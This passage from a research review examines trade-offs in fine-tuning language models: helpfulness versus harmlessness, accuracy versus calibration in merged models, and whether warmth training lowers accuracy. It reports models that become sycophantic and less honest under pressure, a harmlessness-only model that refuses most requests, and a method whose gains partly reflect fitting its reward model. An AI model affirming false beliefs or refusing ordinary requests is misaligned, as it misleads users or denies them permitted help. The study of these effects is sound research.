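Averaging did much worse in Li and colleagues' GAPO experiments with Mistral-7B, where separate weighted runs completely dominated the averaged networks. They averaged a network trained only for harmlessness, which refused most requests, with one trained only for helpfulness, which was far more harmful than the starting model. Rame and colleagues' theoretical argument for averaging assumes that the weights stay close together, which may explain why averaging did worse here.

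Averaging can also fill gaps between models trained for both traits. Tsoi and Dönmez, whose MODPO experiments tested measures of conflict, also trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights. They then averaged neighbouring pairs and compared the results with models trained directly at the weights in between. The averaged models differed from the directly trained ones by a mean of 1.11 points on the helpfulness scale and 1.18 on the harm scale, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 when using the nearest trained model instead. At *w* = 0.9, near the end of the range, averaging missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin. Each model was trained with only one seed, so some of these differences may be noise.

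### One model for every balance

A single network can also cover the whole range if the prompt states the desired balance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* trained a model called MAESTRO with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the method shifts towards the balances that the current model serves worst. The paper compared it with several cheaper alternatives to separate runs, using five seeds each. These are the results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails:

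| Method | How it sets the balance | GPU hours | Hypervolume (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Averages two single-trait networks | 18.5 | 8.79 ± 0.08 |
| Bone soups | Averages two networks trained on mixed rewards | At least 18.8 | 9.48 ± 0.11 |
| Rewards-in-Context | States target rewards in the prompt | 20.1 | 6.60 ± 0.22 |
| Panacea | Changes values inside the network | 20.4 | 7.72 ± 0.32 |
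| MAESTRO | States the weights in the prompt | 9.0 | 10.59 ± 0.22 |

MAESTRO's lead over bone soups is large compared with the variation between seeds. But on a summarisation task, their hypervolumes were 1.478 and 1.470, too close to tell apart.

The choice of balances during training strongly affected the front. With mostly even balances, the model did well on harmlessness and helpfulness, but its front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Training mostly on extreme balances restored the range. An investigator who had tried only even balances might have concluded that one model couldn't cover the trade-off between humour and helpfulness.

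### Gradient-based methods

A trait's gradient is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the trait fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the two traits' gradients. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step in its direction improves both traits.

In a toy network with two weights, the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness might be (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their shortest weighted average is (0.4, 0.8), and moving in that direction raises both traits at a rate of 0.8. This equal pace can hold back a trait that has more room to improve. GAPO, the method in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power *p*. With *p* = 1, the gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their shortest weighted average is (0.5, 0.5). Moving in this direction raises helpfulness at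 a rate of 1 and harmlessness at 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The scores come from reward models, and higher is better on both traits:

| Training of Mistral-7B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | No |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | Yes |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | Yes |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | No |
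| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | No |
| GAPO, *p* = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | Yes |
| GAPO, *p* = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | Yes |

Both GAPO models improved on the starting model by more than 5 points on each trait, whereas each single-trait model gained on one trait and lost heavily on the other. Choosing between the two single-trait models by coin toss would average only 1.16 for helpfulness and 0.64 for harmlessness, which is worse than the starting model. Training hard for one trait therefore shows how much the other can suffer, without establishing that the loss is necessary.

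Each run of MGDA or GAPO produces one model. A variant, P-GAPO, weights the rescaled gradients by the developer's preferences, so runs with different preferences can trace a front. P-GAPO beat an ordinary weighted sum at balanced weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. To estimate the front, an investigator should pool the models from both methods and keep those that no other model dominates.

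Computing separate gradients for a network with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so GAPO uses only those of the last layer. PAMA, by He and Maghsudi, uses advantages instead of comparing gradients. An advantage estimates how much better an output is than expected on a given trait. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the weighted average closest to zero, which is the smallest advantage. Applied to a single answer, this rule rewards the answer only if it is better than expected on every trait.

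PAMA raised both rewards further than a fixed weighted sum did in three tests: positive and long film reviews with the original GPT-2, humour and length with GPT-2 XL, and harmlessness and length with Llama-2-7B. A version of MGDA was often unstable. The comparisons with the weighted sum show that both rewards could have been higher, but not that every other weighting would have fallen short too. For example, a different balance between humour and length may have given much better results.

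The theory behind these methods guarantees only that training approaches a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the network improves both traits. A better model may still exist further away. A model at a peak for one trait also counts as stationary, even if the other trait could still improve without lowering the first. Reaching a stationary point therefore does not prove that the traits intrinsically conflict.

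### Why an attained front is a lower bound

Apart from measurement error, the best possible front must be at least as good as any front that models have attained. Rame and colleagues note that better starting models, data, algorithms or settings could all improve the results, and that the true front is unknown in real applications. They therefore define Pareto optimality relative to a training procedure.

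Even separate runs can fall short of their own objective. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, MAESTRO, a model that has to serve every balance, matched or exceeded separate runs that each trained a model for one balance. In theory, each separate run should do at least as well as MAESTRO at its own balance, so where MAESTRO exceeded them, the separate runs had not found the best network for their own weighted sum.

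Unequal tuning can also change the estimated front. A developer who tries twenty settings for a new method and one for an old method may get a better front from the new one even if the two are equally good. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rebuilt two methods, Panacea and MO-ODPO, because it had to, and tried three learning rates for each. MO-ODPO's front still collapsed, although its inventors had reported a wide front after training a larger model for longer and updating all its weights. The collapse is weak evidence about MO-ODPO and even weaker evidence that the traits conflict.

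A fair comparison of training methods should give each one the same starting model, data, computing budget and number of tuning attempts. A test of whether two traits conflict should instead include the best result from any method. Extra tuning for one method does no harm in this test, provided the investigator checks the winning model on fresh data.

### Picking winners from noisy scores

Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If ten models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. There are more chances for this error when estimating a Pareto front, because a model can get onto the front through luck on either trait.

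Selecting models by test score can also falsely refute a conflict between traits. Suppose the targets are 75% on each of two traits, and ten models all have true scores of 74% on both. With independent tests of 1,000 questions per trait, at least one of the ten will appear to meet both targets nearly half the time. If retested on new questions, that model has about a 6% chance of meeting both targets again.

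Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this effect by searching for classifiers with high precision and recall on credit data. They selected a front on one set of data, the validation set, and scored the chosen models again on a separate test set. Some of them now dominated others, so they calculated two hypervolumes, an optimistic one from the best of the selected models and a pessimistic one from the worst. These are their results for random forests, a type of classifier built from many decision trees:

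| Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic test hypervolume | Pessimistic test hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Increasing the search from 200 settings to 500 improved the front on the validation data but worsened the pessimistic result on new data. A developer who chose a model from the larger search could have ended up with a worse one than the smaller search would have given.

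The investigator should therefore fix the list of models before looking at the fresh scores and report all of them, including any that another model now dominates. Dropping those models and calling the rest the new front would bring back the selection bias. Feurer and colleagues suggest concluding that one method has a larger hypervolume than another only if the first method's pessimistic figure is higher than the second's optimistic figure.

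More data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a large enough sample can approximately reveal all the truly optimal models. But some models that look optimal on the sample may be close to a truly optimal one on only some of the traits.

Testing on new questions also doesn't correct for a biased scorer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored its models' answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that its training had fitted the original reward models more than the traits. When a model appears to show that two traits don't conflict, scoring its answers with a second reward model is a useful check.

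### Alignment and calibration

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025, revised July 2026), Hu, Minixhofer and Collier used weight averaging to study a drawback of instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They merged pretrained Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the instruction-tuned versions that the developers had released.

They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they grouped answers by the model's confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Instruction tuning made calibration much worse in every model they tested. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

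The team varied the share of instruction-tuned weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The merges required no further training. They mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows a curved path between the two sets of weights, but simple averaging gave similar results. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, several merged models were more accurate than both of their parents:

| Model | Pretrained: accuracy, ECE | Instruction-tuned: accuracy, ECE | Merged: accuracy, ECE | Instruction-tuned share |
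|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4%, 0.024 | 39.8%, 0.533 | 44.3%, 0.219 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4%, 0.037 | 47.8%, 0.478 | 51.9%, 0.219 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1%, 0.044 | 32.8%, 0.469 | 37.8%, 0.267 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6%, 0.063 | 43.1%, 0.451 | 45.8%, 0.192 | 0.7 |

The merged Gemma-3-27B recovered about 59% of the calibration lost in instruction tuning, and the merged Gemma-3-12B about 62%.

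Selection bias is unlikely to explain the accuracy gains, even though these are the best of nine merges. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is less than half a point. For Gemma-3-27B, every merge with a share between 0.2 and 0.6 beat the better parent by at least 1.5 points. Gains were less consistent on other tests. For example, no spherical merge of Gemma-3-12B beat its instruction-tuned parent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

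Suppose a model must reach an accuracy of at least 50% on MMLU-Pro with an ECE of at most 0.25. Neither released version of Gemma-3-27B meets both targets, but the half-and-half merge, which is the same size, does. Accuracy and calibration therefore don't conflict at those levels for a model of that size. The merge also beats the instruction-tuned model on both measures, so that model's lower accuracy and poorer calibration were avoidable.

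The merge does not dominate the pretrained model, which is still much better calibrated. Nor does it show that a model can keep everything else that instruction tuning provides. The results for Gemma-3-12B show what the merges gave up:

| Instruction-tuned share | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ECE | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics | Safety (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
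| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

The most accurate merge on MMLU-Pro follows instructions only about half as well as the instruction-tuned model. A merge with a 0.9 share of the instruction-tuned model keeps nearly all of that model's ability to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is about a fifth lower. But its score on ToxiGen, a toxic language test, is 28 points lower. ToxiGen scores hardly change between shares of 0 and 0.5, which may mean the test has a floor and measures safety only coarsely in this range.

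Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. Their ToxiGen results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, since all nine merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model. They do recommend thorough safety testing before anyone uses a merged model.

The losses in instruction following and safety don't prove an intrinsic trade-off either, because the merges cover only one path between two existing networks. A different recipe might keep those traits and restore calibration. For example, temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after training without changing which answer it ranks highest, so it can improve calibration at the same multiple-choice accuracy. Hu and colleagues point out that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve open-ended writing. It is still a direct way to test whether a model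 must be poorly calibrated to be accurate on a multiple-choice test.

Merging can also make a specialist model safer. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combined the weight changes from specialist training with those from alignment training (*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*). The merged models were safer than the specialists and remained useful in their fields.

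## Control runs for fine-tuning: the dispute over warmth and accuracy

Fine-tuning a model to sound warmer changes more than its tone, because the training examples also have their own topics, length and layout, and come from another writer. If the model then becomes less accurate, any of these could be the cause. A control run helps separate them by matching the run of interest in everything except the factor under test. Two teams have fine-tuned models on warm versions of conversations from the same public collection, but they used different controls and disagree about whether warmth caused the drop in accuracy.

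### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 responses in them to sound like a close and supportive friend without changing the facts. The team then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train five models, ranging in size from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewrites. They compared each original model with its fine-tuned version after two passes through the data, when its warmth had nearly stopped rising.

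Both versions answered the same questions in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Errors rose on all four tests:

| Test | What it measures | Rise in errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Not promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the test and the model. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as a belief, so the warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often affirmed the user's beliefs whether or not they were true.

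### Four checks on the cause

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether fine-tuning had caused general damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A broad loss of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the lower accuracy of the other four models, although a multiple-choice test may miss a loss that appears only when a model writes freely.

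Answer length explained little of the effect of warmth on accuracy. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original answers 877. Longer answers were more accurate by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the 143-character difference would account for about half a point. Adding length to the regression lowered the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

As a third check, the team ran a control in the opposite direction, training Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested.

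Finally, the team skipped fine-tuning and asked the same three models for warmth in the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Accuracy often fell, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, both when users stated false beliefs. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so forgetting can't explain these drops.

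### What each control measures

Suppose that the effects of training simply add up. Let *D* be the change in a model's score from training on these conversations at all, and *R* the change from replacing the original responses with another model's rewrites. Let *W* be the effect of a warm tone and *C* the effect of a cold one. Each comparison then measures a different sum:

| Comparison | What the difference in scores measures |
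|---|---|
| Warm model minus starting model | *D* + *R* + *W* |
| Cold model minus starting model | *D* + *R* + *C* |
| Warm model minus cold model | *W* − *C* |
| Model trained on the original responses minus starting model | *D* |
| Warm model minus model trained on the original responses | *R* + *W* |

The cold control shows that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to lower accuracy, but *D* and *R* could still be nonzero. If training on the rewrites lowered accuracy by 5 points and a direct, concise style raised it by 5, the cold model's accuracy wouldn't change. If a warm model then lost 7 points, only 2 of them would be due to its warmth. Llama-70B became slightly more accurate after cold training, so a cold style may well improve accuracy by itself.

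The two sets of rewrites also differed in more than tone. According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o made the cold set by removing the warmth from the warm set, so the cold responses were rewritten twice. The cold instructions asked for concise answers and kept bullet points and numbered lists, while the warm instructions asked for a casual style with occasional asides. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o itself, they used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.25 for the warm run and 0.1 for the cold run, because cold training was less stable at higher rates. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may differ in other ways, and conclude that warmth "probably" drives the loss of accuracy.

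The study didn't include a neutral control, which would have measured *D* directly by training a model on the same conversations with the responses unchanged.

### Adding a neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions of it. The neutral version kept ChatGPT's original responses. The warm version replaced every response with a rewrite based on the earlier study's instructions. The adaptive version used rewrites whose tone suited the request: direct for factual questions, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medical or safety matters, and warm for personal troubles.

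They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version, using the same settings. The table gives the models' scores on the four benchmarks that both studies used. "Extra loss" is how much more the warm model's score fell than the neutral model's, so a negative number means the warm model did better.

| Model | Test | Start | Neutral | Warm | Warm model's loss (points) | Extra loss (points) |
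|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 9 | 0 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 6 | 4 |
| | MedQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 3 | 1 |
| | MASK | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 8 | −8 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 6 | −3 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 9 | 4 |
| | MedQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 4 | 1 |
| | MASK | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | −34 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2 | −1 |
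| | TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 5 | −9 |
| | MedQA | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 9 | −1 |
| | MASK | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 11 | −15 |

MASK, the benchmark that supplied the Disinfo prompts, here measures honesty by testing whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly.

The share of the warm model's loss that appears only with the warm rewrites is

(*neutral* − *warm*) / (*start* − *warm*).

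Warmth accounts for none of Llama's accuracy loss on TruthfulQA, because the neutral model lost just as much. Averaged over the three factual tests (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA), warmth's share of the loss is 28% for Llama and 11% for Qwen3. It is negative for DeepSeek, whose neutral model lost 9.0 points on average and warm model only 5.3. Across all three models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 after warm training.

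Shi and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to distribution shift, meaning that the training text differs from what the model would write itself or is tested on. ShareGPT consists of long, meandering chats with an older assistant, while the tests are mostly single questions. The same explanation comes up in the dispute over safety training and reasoning.

The near-zero share is a rough estimate because TruthfulQA had 790 questions. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the difference between two scores of 0.65 has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The scores could therefore tie even if warmth truly lowered accuracy by 4 points.

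### Who wrote the training responses

The neutral model was trained on ChatGPT's original text, and the warm model was trained on rewrites of it. The difference between them is therefore *R* + *W*, the effect of rewriting plus the effect of warmth, which equals *W* only if rewriting has no effect.

DeepSeek's results suggest that rewriting itself affected scores. Excluding the empathy test, its warm version beat its neutral version on eight of ten tests, including logic puzzles (0.46 to 0.39) and programming (0.66 to 0.61). A friendly tone is unlikely to make a model better at programming. The rewrites may have been cleaner or more consistent than the original responses, or closer to what the model would have written itself. If rewriting added 3 points on TruthfulQA, Llama's tie would mean that warmth lowered the score by 3.

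The adaptive version offers a way round this problem, because it also consists of rewrites. On the three factual tests, the warm and adaptive models had almost identical averages, within 0.1 points of each other. On MASK, the warm model scored lower for all three starting models:

| Model | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.57 | 0.72 |

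When authorship was more closely matched, a uniformly warm tone did not visibly reduce factual knowledge, but it lowered honesty under pressure by an average of 15 points.

Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. A friendlier version of a response might leave out a correction, and a model trained on it would learn the omission along with the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of their warm rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 had been faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or more than 200 responses, could have contained errors. Checking a few hundred rewrites for lost facts and softened corrections would take little effort compared with another training run.

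### Why the two studies can both be right

The result of a neutral control holds only for the training recipe used. Shi and colleagues used ten times as many conversations as the earlier study and twice the learning rate, so their training may have done more general damage. Their models were also all small, and neutral training may well harm an 8-billion-parameter model without harming a 70-billion-parameter one. The only model in both studies, Llama-3.1-8B, is the one whose MMLU score fell in the earlier study, which didn't include a cold control for it.

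The tests differed too. In the first study, the models answered every factual question in free text. In the second, TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, so a warm model could not soften or pad its answers. TriviaQA remained open-ended, and there the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each lost 4 points more than the neutral versions. But the second study scored those answers by automatic text matching, which can penalise a correct answer for being phrased differently.

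The system prompt used in testing may also have hidden some of the effect. On ten of the eleven tests, the starting Llama model's scores match those that Shi and colleagues report for a prompt telling the model to focus on accuracy and avoid emotional language. If they tested the warm models with the same prompt, it would have countered the tone those models had learned in training. It didn't remove that tone entirely, since warm Llama still scored 4.28 out of 5 for empathy on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, up from 3.47 before training.

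### Training data that resembles the tests

If distribution shift causes the loss, training data closer to the tests should reduce it. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 prompts, most of them from datasets related to their tests. This time, GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the adaptive response to each prompt from scratch.

The factual losses nearly disappeared on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, where the warm models averaged only 0.6 points below their starting models and slightly above the adaptive ones. A model can therefore learn from warm responses without losing much accuracy on these tests.

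But the new data changed several things at once. With fewer examples and the same batch size, each model received about 150 updates, compared with about 500 on ShareGPT. Some prompts came from the training portions of the benchmarks themselves, which could raise scores whatever the tone. The models also gained much less warmth:

| Model | Change in CounselBench score, warm ShareGPT data | Change, warm task-aligned data |
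|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.81 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.05 | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | +0.94 | +0.09 |

The two sets of losses are therefore not compared at an equal gain in warmth. However, CounselBench has only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health, so these models may have become warmer in ways it doesn't measure. The new data also had no neutral version, so *D* is unknown for this recipe.

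The gap in honesty remained:

| Model | Start | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With 125 prompts, the gaps between the warm and adaptive versions are about 2.5, 5 and 1.1 standard errors. Only DeepSeek's gap could easily be sampling error in the test, although variation between training runs adds uncertainty. All three warm models also scored below their starting models. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that warmth is harmless.

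The results don't prove that tone alone caused the difference between the warm and adaptive models. The adaptive responses used a firm tone for prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, which made up 14.6% of the data. GPT-4o may have corrected the user more often in those responses than in the warm ones. In that case, the adaptive models learned different content as well as a different style, and warm responses that made the same corrections might have taught the same honesty.

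Shi and colleagues also tested whether emotional messages widen the gap, as in the first study. They placed a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each question. On TruthfulQA, the scores of both the starting and the warm Llama were almost unchanged. The starting DeepSeek model gained 2 points and the warm one lost 1. This is weak evidence against the larger effect the first team found, because these warm models were barely warmer than the originals on CounselBench.

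### Rewarding empathy with reinforcement learning

Because RL trains a model on its own responses, unfamiliar text is much less of a problem. Shi and colleagues ran a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model rewarded responses for understanding the user's situation, expressing warmth and meeting the user's needs. General quality made up a smaller part of the reward, and very long responses lost points.

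After 500 steps, empathy on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and MASK from 0.26 to 0.20, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K didn't change and MedQA rose by 2 points. The drop is about two standard errors on TriviaQA but only about one on MASK. The pattern resembles the SFT results, with a possible decline in recall and honesty but none in reasoning.

This experiment also lacked a control. The prompts all came from emotional conversations, and RL on such prompts might change a model's factual answers whatever the reward. Another run could use the same prompts and number of steps but reward only general quality. If the TriviaQA score fell by 6 points in that run too, the reward for empathy would not be the cause.

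### Training a model on its own answers

In a self-generated control, the investigator has the starting model answer the training prompts, then fine-tunes it on those answers. This removes almost all the unfamiliar text from SFT. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used this control to study why harmless training data can make models less safe.

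The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two general-purpose sets of questions and answers, each with 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. The fine-tuned models complied with many more of 440 unsafe requests than the original model did. When the researchers repeated the training with the same questions but the model's own answers, compliance rose far less. For one dataset, it fell after the first pass through the data, then ended slightly above where it had started. Most of the increase therefore came from the content or format of the datasets' answers, and little came from the fine-tuning process itself.

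There is a mathematical reason to expect this. SFT moves a model's weights in the direction that makes the training answers more probable. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and the answers are random samples from the model itself, the average direction at the start is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The individual samples still push the weights about, and choosing answers in some other way, such as always taking the most likely word, removes the exact balance. But there is no steady pull away from the starting model. A self-generated control therefore measures the cost of the procedure and leaves out the cost of learning from someone else's text.

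The model could also rewrite its own answers in both a warm tone and a plain one. Comparing a copy trained on the warm rewrites with a copy trained on the plain ones would come close to isolating *W*, because the same model would have written both sets.

Fraser and colleagues also show how much results can vary between training seeds. They trained five models per setting, and in the most extreme case the share of unsafe requests a model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. If accuracy varies nearly as much, many of the differences between neutral and warm models could come from the seed.

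### Changing the tone with a prompt

Prompts allow a quicker test, because the weights stay the same. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Four of them are enough to show that warmth and inaccuracy can come apart:

| Model | Prompt | Empathy (CounselBench) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Minimal | 3.47 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
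| | Close friend | 4.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| | Extreme empathy | 4.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| | Accuracy first | 3.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Minimal | 3.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| | Close friend | 4.34 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| | Extreme empathy | 4.73 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| | Accuracy first | 3.79 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The "close friend" prompt comes from the first study. With it, Llama scored 16 points lower on TruthfulQA and 12 points lower on MedQA than with the minimal prompt. No training took place, so forgetting and distribution shift in the training data cannot explain these drops. However, the comparison slightly overstates the effect of warmth, because only the minimal prompt includes an instruction to focus on accuracy.

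Yet much of the accuracy loss was avoidable. In both models, the "extreme empathy" prompt, which makes emotional connection the highest priority, produced more accurate answers than the "close friend" prompt, and they were at least as empathetic. Something in the wording of the "close friend" prompt, perhaps its casual style, reduced accuracy more than warmth required. The "accuracy first" prompt, which makes warmth the second priority, made Llama both warmer and more accurate than the minimal prompt did on every test in the table. It added much less warmth than the other two, so warmth and accuracy may still conflict in Llama at an empathy score near 4.7.

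Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran a similar test on eight frontier models from 2026. A model playing the user sent five messages in each conversation, often repeating a request or pushing back. An AI judge then scored separately whether the model under test had been sycophantic and whether it had failed to acknowledge the user's feelings and choices properly.

Scoring warmth and accuracy separately matters because some tests treat any sympathy for the user as a step towards sycophancy, so a warm model fails even if it corrects the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting warmth or agreement as sycophancy only when it makes the answer less sound, for example when the model leaves out a needed correction.

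With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios but rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic but colder. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4% of scenarios, while failures to acknowledge the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four of the models:

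| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

None of the four models became colder. With the balanced prompt, each failed to acknowledge the user in at most 2 of 110 scenarios. The models therefore did not need their usual sycophancy to stay as warm as usual. GPT-6-Astra is a counterexample to any claim that a model of its size must exceed 10% on sycophancy to stay below 2% on coldness, at least as this benchmark measures them.

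The team knew the scoring rules when it wrote the balanced prompt, so the prompt may work less well elsewhere. Sycophancy was also 5 to 18 points lower with the accuracy prompt, so there may still be a real trade-off at the lowest rates of sycophancy. Finally, a prompt that helps a frontier model doesn't show what fine-tuning does to a small one.

### The runs that would settle the dispute

The two disputed questions need different runs. Finding out whether warm training caused the loss requires controls that separate *D*, *R* and *W*. Finding out whether the loss was avoidable requires an attempt to train a model that is both warm and accurate. Six versions of the training data would cover both:

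| Training responses | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model's own answers | The starting model | The cost of the fine-tuning procedure |
| ChatGPT's original responses | Own answers | The effect of unfamiliar text |
| Neutral rewrites by GPT-4o | Original responses | The effect of rewriting |
| Warm rewrites by GPT-4o | Neutral rewrites | The effect of warmth |
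| Cold rewrites by GPT-4o | Neutral rewrites | The effect of coldness |
| Warm rewrites that keep every correction firm | Neutral and warm rewrites | Whether a model can be warm without the loss |

Every version should use the same conversations, learning rate and number of updates. GPT-4o should make all the rewrites directly from the original responses, under the same rules for length and layout, and people should check samples of each set for changed facts. The last version follows a suggestion by Ibrahim and colleagues to train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. If that requires extra conversations in which the user is mistaken, the other five versions need them too.

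The models should include Llama-3.1-8B, which the studies have in common, and at least one of the larger models from the first study. Each should answer the same questions in free text and as multiple choice, with and without a false belief from the user, and under a system prompt that doesn't mention tone. The investigator also has to measure warmth, because a version that barely changes the tone can't show how much warmth reduces accuracy.

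Training each version with five seeds would take 30 runs per starting model. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and two versions give different results on 10% of 2,000 shared questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95 points. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.7 points, so the runs would be precise enough to detect an effect near 7.43 points.

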